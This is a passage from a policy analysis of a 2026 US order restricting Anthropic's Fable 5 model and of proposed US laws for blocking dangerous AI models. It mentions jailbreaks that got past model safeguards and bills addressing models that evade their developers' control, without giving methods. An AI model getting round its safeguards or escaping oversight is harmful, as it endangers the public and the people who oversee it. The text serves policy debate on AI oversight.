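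Anthropic's July draft also lists fixing "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as a benign use that its classifiers should allow. That suggests Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to do something harmless. But Anthropic published the list after the dispute, so it is weak evidence of what the company thought in June.

The order would also be discriminatory if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything that worried officials about Fable 5, because they would have singled out one company for a risk that others shared, much as the British Treasury did with Bank Mellat. CNAS notes that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, yet the government did not restrict that model. If Fable 5 could do much more than GPT-5.5, the difference in treatment was reasonable.

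Even then, officials could have required information and further tests. An ordinary request had got past the safeguards, so it was sensible to find out what else people could get with the same wording.

Whether the restriction was proportionate therefore depends on whether the technique unlocked abilities that weaker models lack, beyond the examples in Amazon's report. If it didn't, there was no serious danger for Amodei to ignore, and it doesn't matter whether he refused to cooperate. Nobody has published a test that shows whether the technique unlocked such abilities.

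Officials had to decide before they could know the answer, so it is fairer to judge them by what they could have found out. Axios reports that after Anthropic learned of the coming controls, Amodei and his colleagues told the administration that other models could do the same. Officials could have checked this by running Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which would probably have taken hours or days, much less time than the order remained in force.

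While CAISI ran those tests, the government could have justified pausing Fable 5 alone for a few days, with a set end date. If the other models matched Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks, officials could have lifted the pause and continued to look for more serious failures. If Fable 5 did much better than the other models, officials would have had evidence for extending the pause.

### An invented model that helps novices make a virus

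In a hypothetical biological case, a hosted model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous virus. In a trial with a harmless substitute, 36 of 120 novices (30%) complete the main laboratory steps with the model. In the comparison group, which has the internet and older AI models, 12 of 120 (10%) succeed. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 30. Outside testers then find a simple jailbreak that gets the same advice from the public version.

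This evidence is much stronger than anything published about Fable 5. The comparison group had older AI models, so the trial measures how much risk the new model adds beyond theirs. It doesn't measure how many people want to make the virus or whether they could get the materials, but the possible harm is so severe and irreversible that officials needn't wait for those answers before acting.

The obvious measure is to fix the jailbreak and limit detailed advice on dangerous viruses to vetted laboratories. This would mainly burden honest virologists, particularly those at small or poorly funded institutions that struggle to prove their credentials. The developer would need to check applications quickly, because vaccine researchers might lose time while they wait.

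Officials should try this limit before a suspension, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the virus would cause losses of $10 trillion, the limit costs lawful users $20 million a year, and a suspension costs them $20 billion a year. The limit is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than two in a million, while a suspension has to lower it by more than one in 500. If the model raises that chance by one in 1,000, the limit is worthwhile even if it removes only a hundredth of the increase, but a suspension costs more than it saves even if it removes all of it.

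If the increase in the yearly chance of an attack were one in 100, a suspension could be worthwhile, but only if the limit left much of that increase in place. Officials should compare the suspension with the limit rather than with doing nothing. If the limit already removes 90% of the increase, a suspension can lower the yearly chance by only another one in 1,000, which is too little to justify its extra cost.

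The result of the test changes if certain facts are different:

| If this is true | The likely result |
|---|---|
| A downloadable model already gives the same help | The limit is no longer suitable, and governments should concentrate on DNA screening and other defences |
| Outside testers still get the advice after the fix | A suspension may become necessary until better safeguards pass |
| The trial finds no clear difference, like the one in Boston | A temporary limit may be reasonable while researchers run a larger trial, but a suspension is not |
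| The developer is about to publish the weights | Delaying publication may be the mildest measure that works, because nobody can recall the copies later |

If officials restrict one model, they should apply the same limit to any other model that produces a similar result, whichever company built it. They should also agree in advance on an outside test for lifting the restriction, because the developer's own assurance would not be enough. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for 11 months.

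## Who should decide, and by what procedure?

In the United States, executive branch officials decide when to seek limits on a frontier model, and they mostly seek them through formally voluntary agreements. Several proposals in Congress would give the Commerce Department explicit power to block dangerous models. The most detailed proposal could have permitted an order much like the one in June, but the Commerce Secretary would have had to give reasons, hold a hearing if Anthropic asked for one, and let the order expire.

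### Voluntary review and its critics

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic. Order 14409 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models, lasting up to 30 days, and explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. Officials finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check which models it covers or what officials do when a model performs badly.

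Critics call this licensing in practice. A company effectively needs a licence if it expects to suffer for going ahead without permission, whatever the law says. They can point to the delay of GPT-5.6 and to Kessler's warning about companies that don't follow the process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

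The administration says companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release their models. This is true under the executive order, since a developer that skipped the review would not break any of the order's rules. It is less convincing in practice, because the department that tests models can also send export-control letters. The clearest evidence for the administration's claim would be a company that declined the review, released its model and suffered no consequences.

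If the critics are right, the voluntary system may treat developers worse than an open licensing system would. A licensing statute would normally set out what an applicant must show and how to appeal. Under the voluntary system, a developer waiting for informal approval has a 30-day limit on the review, but no published criteria and no decision to challenge.

The White House has also obtained promises about how companies supervise themselves. Six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord in September. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that they had agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

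- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These pledges are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release several models before the auditor reports. An auditor might find a weak safeguard that the company had missed, but that would not in itself give the auditor the power to delay a release.

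### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties and a referral to two committees. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, which was only seven weeks old according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since released a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

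Two stricter proposals followed. On 19 November, House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of what became the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Senate leaders from both parties were also negotiating a bill in September but had not published a text (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

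The table also includes a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. The table is based on the text of the July FRONTIER Act and, for the newer House and Senate bills, on Hashim and colleagues. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) is the source for the Senate negotiations, and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) is the source for Anthropic's draft.

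| Proposal | When officials could block a model | Who decides | Who tests models | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | It presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | Private evaluators with a government licence | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | It is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards | Commerce Department | Private evaluators | Keeps stronger state laws |
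| MONITOR Act | Until the regulator approves its release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private evaluators | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft | It seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Officials consider it unsafe | Still under negotiation in September | Government auditors | Overrides state laws on certain risks |
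| Anthropic's draft | It poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department | Private evaluators registered with the government | Overrides some state laws |

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon in its present form. This Congress ends in early January, when any bills it hasn't passed will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump also said in September that existing powers were adequate, and Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, took this as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules. But it is doubtful that the export-control power officials used in June legally applies to people who use a model online.

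### Misuse or loss of control?

A law written for models that escape human control may not help when a person directs a model to do harm. The July FRONTIER Act covers both. It applies to models that help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, provided the help isn't publicly available. It also applies to cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and to models that evade their developer's or user's control. The bill could therefore apply when a criminal directs a model step by step, whereas California's SB 53 covers cyber attacks only when they happen without such direction.

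The Senate negotiators also have misuse in mind. One aide gave Rozen the example of a bad actor using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyber attacks and models that evade their developer's controls but, as Politico described it, doesn't mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

The SAFE AI Act draft includes a broad power to block dangerous models, which could cover models that outsiders might misuse. But its most distinctive parts concern models that act on their own. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Deliberate misuse by a terrorist is a different problem, which the draft's safety standards would have to address. Under the MONITOR Act, coverage of misuse would likewise depend partly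 on what the regulator requires for approval.

The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly a response to loss of control over AI. In the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, supporters describe it as a basic safety mechanism for AI agents that can act independently, and one compares it to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. A reliable off switch would also help stop misuse of a hosted model, but someone would still have to decide when the danger justified using it.

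### How an emergency order would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, sets out the most complete procedure. It would let the Commerce Secretary first issue a provisional order, then replace it with a final order if the evidence still supported it.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding with the facts and main reasons |
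| Developer's chance to respond | Before the order, unless the risk is too imminent; then an expedited hearing on request | The Secretary must first decide any request for a hearing |
| Time limit | 45 days at most | 90 days, renewable only on a new finding |
| Who receives the reasons | The developer and Congress | The public as well, with redactions |
| Court review | Almost none until a final order | Federal trial court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |

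The developer has ten days to ask for the expedited hearing. The Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days, share all the information behind the order, and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define adequate evidence. A judge can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary, unlawful or an abuse of discretion. Judges applying that standard usually ask whether an official considered the evidence and explained the decision sensibly, rather than whether they themselves would have decided the same way.

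Every order must also state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift an order once those conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer within 14 days when a developer asks for it to be lifted. Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A wilful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison.

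These rules would fix several weaknesses of the June order. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and give Anthropic a way back to the market. He would also have had less freedom to choose another legal tool, because the bill makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign military intelligence. The bill partly addresses this by covering any action that rests "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

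### How high is the threshold?

The July bill defines "imminent" more broadly than the word suggests. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. It is imminent if it is "present or impending". Because this test applies to the risk rather than the attack, officials could argue that a serious jailbreak creates a present risk as soon as someone discovers it, even if they know of nobody who plans to use it, though a judge might expect more.

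The bill is also ambiguous about marginal risk. It excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), such as a textbook, but a rival chatbot doesn't count as such a source. Anthropic's main defence in June was that GPT-5.5 and other models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. Under this bill, Anthropic would have had to argue instead that help from a rival model is already "publicly available", or that Fable 5 would not have materially contributed to an attack.

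If developers could avoid suspension by showing that rivals' models give the same dangerous help, officials might be unable to act against any of them. But if officials ignored rivals' models entirely, they could suspend a model without reducing the danger. Congress could avoid both problems by letting officials apply one limit to all models that give the same dangerous help.

An emergency order doesn't have to pass the full proportionality test either. The bill lets the Secretary restrict only some users, uses or means of access, or allow a model to operate with specified safeguards. But the Secretary doesn't have to choose the mildest measure that works, or weigh the benefits that lawful users would lose. The bill does require this kind of weighing when private evaluators judge whether a company's precautions are good enough.

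### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic has proposed rules for when the government may block a model. It published a policy framework in June 2026 and later turned it into a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Independent evaluators would periodically assess a developer and its models, and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger they found. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

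Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The draft is weaker because its list of dangers is narrower, and officials could block a model only for a danger on that list. Both proposals use the same casualty and damage figures, which also appear in SB 53. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a limit after losing access to its foreign market in June, but it also has a reasonable argument that a power to withdraw products needs clear boundaries.

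Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Much of this concerns AI systems that speed up their own development, but testing before release and government power to intervene would also apply to misuse.

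David Sacks, who defended the June order, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that large companies support rules because they can afford to follow them and smaller competitors can't. Auditors, security staff and months of testing take up a much smaller share of income at a company with $20 billion in revenue than at a start-up. Established companies can also shape the rules to fit what they already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, so Amodei is not the first head of a leading developer to ask for regulation.

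How much a law entrenches large companies depends on who has to follow it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits once they reached $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Few start-ups would reach either level. However, a company that spent $12 billion on AI but had little revenue could build a very dangerous model without needing an evaluator.

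Amodei's proposed wait might even help competitors, since it would delay whichever company had the strongest model and give others time to catch up. The risk of regulatory capture is greater when companies and officials write the standards together in private. The six companies in the SI Force accord helped set their own deadlines, while smaller developers and users had no comparable role. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other groups in a letter urging the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards (ARI, 2026). Public standards would be easier for smaller developers to challenge, but large companies would still lobby over them.

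### Should developers need a licence?

A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas an emergency power leaves it available until officials act against it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear or officials are slow, because a delay in licensing hurts the developer and lawful users, while a delay in using an emergency power endangers the people an attack might harm.

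The case for licensing is strongest for open-weight models, because an order can't recall copies after the weights are published. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary forbid publication, but officials would have to learn about the danger in time. The Act's general rule lets a developer wait until a new model's release to publish the report on its risks. The largest companies' evaluators might warn the government earlier, but smaller developers wouldn't be required to have an evaluator.

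Licensing also has drawbacks besides the wait. Officials will be blamed if they approve a model that someone later uses in an attack, but few people will notice if a refusal prevents a new medicine or security patch, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. Frequent model updates are another problem. If each one needed approval, a company might have to wait before fixing a jailbreak, but if updates were exempt, it could add dangerous abilities after getting its licence. A possible compromise is to require approval only for substantial modifications, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers retrain it, as the FRONTIER Act does for new risk reports.

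A licence also gives officials regular leverage over every developer. They can delay an approval without giving the real reason, and a company that needs its next model approved may hesitate to criticise them. Emergency orders can be abused too, but each one is an unusual event that the developer can contest. A limited licence for irreversible releases, combined with an emergency power for hosted models, would avoid many of these problems, though it would not stop a foreign company from publishing weights abroad.

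### Speed against a hearing

A government can't always give a developer a hearing before acting. If a jailbreak that reveals workable instructions for a dangerous virus is spreading online, even a week's notice could be too long. The July FRONTIER Act therefore lets the Secretary skip the advance hearing, but requires a written explanation of why the risk was too urgent for one.

A hearing held after a provisional order may come too late to help the developer. Suppose Lutnick had issued a provisional order on 12 June and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next day. He would have had until 13 July to decide, but the actual controls ended on 30 June. A judge could have considered almost nothing in the meantime, because the bill postpones ordinary court review until there is a final order. The bill makes an exception for constitutional challenges to the law and to the Secretary's authority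 under it, but this might not cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid law to punish a company for its opinions.

The bill also sets no minimum period for the advance notice. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes' notice in June, and a future Secretary might argue that similarly short notice was enough. The EU's normal minimum is ten working days, with an exception for urgent cases. A minimum of one or two days would suit most jailbreaks, since the developer could use that time to test a fix and show officials what other models can do.

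In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could similarly let the Secretary suspend a model at once and require a judge to approve the suspension within a few days. The judge would need to decide only whether the government had enough evidence to keep the model offline until a full hearing, not resolve the scientific dispute. Requiring this approval would add little danger because the model would be offline while the judge considered the case.

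Mild restrictions need less procedural protection. An order to limit detailed advice on a few viruses could reasonably last for weeks before a hearing, because it affects few people. A complete suspension should get a hearing much sooner. The July bill sets the same timetable for both, which gives officials little reason to choose the milder order.

### Secrecy against public reasons

Officials have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Publishing a jailbreak lets more people use it, and describing which part of a biological weapon a model explained correctly could help someone check their own work. But if officials publish nothing, nobody outside the government and the company can tell whether a restriction is based on a real danger, a mistake or a grudge.

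The government can usually explain what kind of danger it found without explaining how to exploit it. In June, for example, it could have said whether Fable 5 did better than older models on Amazon's prompts, without revealing the prompts. It could also have named the test that Anthropic's new safeguards had to pass. Once a fix is in place, the government has less reason to keep even the technique secret.

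The July FRONTIER Act gets closer to this balance than the voluntary framework. The Secretary must publish final orders and justify any redactions. Congress must receive every order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. But the Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, which could keep a model offline for more than six weeks. Customers would know only that their service had stopped. A short public notice on the first day, giving the type of risk, the scope of the order and its expiry date, would help them decide whether to wait or switch to another model.

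Developers need more information than the public does because they have to respond to the evidence. The bill entitles a developer to everything the Secretary relied on at the hearing and makes no express exception for classified material. That is fair to the developer, but an intelligence agency might refuse to share what it knows about a foreign group. Lawyers or experts with a security clearance could instead examine the material on the developer's behalf. They could test whether the evidence supports the order, though they couldn't discuss all of it with the engineers who know the model best.

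### Expertise against political independence

Developers know the most about frontier models, but they have a commercial interest in decisions about their own models and their rivals'. Government testers at CAISI have no product to sell, but they belong to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary is a political appointee. Judges are more independent than either group but usually know much less about AI.

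Private evaluators could judge whether developers' precautions are adequate, although the companies they assess may also pay them. An evaluator that finds too many problems could lose its client to a more lenient competitor, as can happen with financial auditors. To prevent this, the July FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show their independence from the industry, and it would revoke the licence of any evaluator that passed inadequate precautions. But victims could sue licensed evaluators only over wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be the main deterrent to lenient assessments.

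Government evaluators would remove the payment problem, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put them inside the companies. They would see models before release and could notice a danger that a visiting auditor would miss. They might also come to share the views of the engineers they work with, or hope for a job at the company. Senator Maria Cantwell has suggested using scientists at the national laboratories, who already study biological and nuclear weapons. They know more about weapons than most AI testers, but would still need access to the models. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. During that period, officials could halt a model without the full testing system to inform their decision.

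The July FRONTIER Act gives experts little control over an emergency order. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that official and can overrule them. A technical assessment is required only before a final order, and only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary can avoid the requirement by never publishing them. Congress could close this gap by setting a deadline for publishing the methods and requiring an assessment for every final order.

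Experts shouldn't make the whole decision, however. A test can show that a model doubles novices' success at a laboratory task, but not how much inconvenience to virologists is worth accepting to reduce the danger. An elected government is better placed to make that judgment, provided it can't alter the test result. CAISI could write and sign the technical assessment, the Secretary could decide how to respond, and a judge could check whether any order followed from the evidence. A Secretary who rejected CAISI's view would have to explain why in writing. This wouldn't prevent political pressure on CAISI, whose staff work for the Secretary, but a signed assessment would make that pressure easier for Congress and the courts to detect.

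State governments provide another check because officials in Washington can't control them. ARI objected that the July bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. In response to similar criticism, Rep. Lori Trahan's office pointed out that the sponsors had narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks the bill itself addresses. California and New York can't stop a dangerous release under their current laws, so the override would have taken away little of their power to block models. But they would have lost disclosures and incident reports, which can reveal a danger that federal officials have missed or prefer not to discuss.
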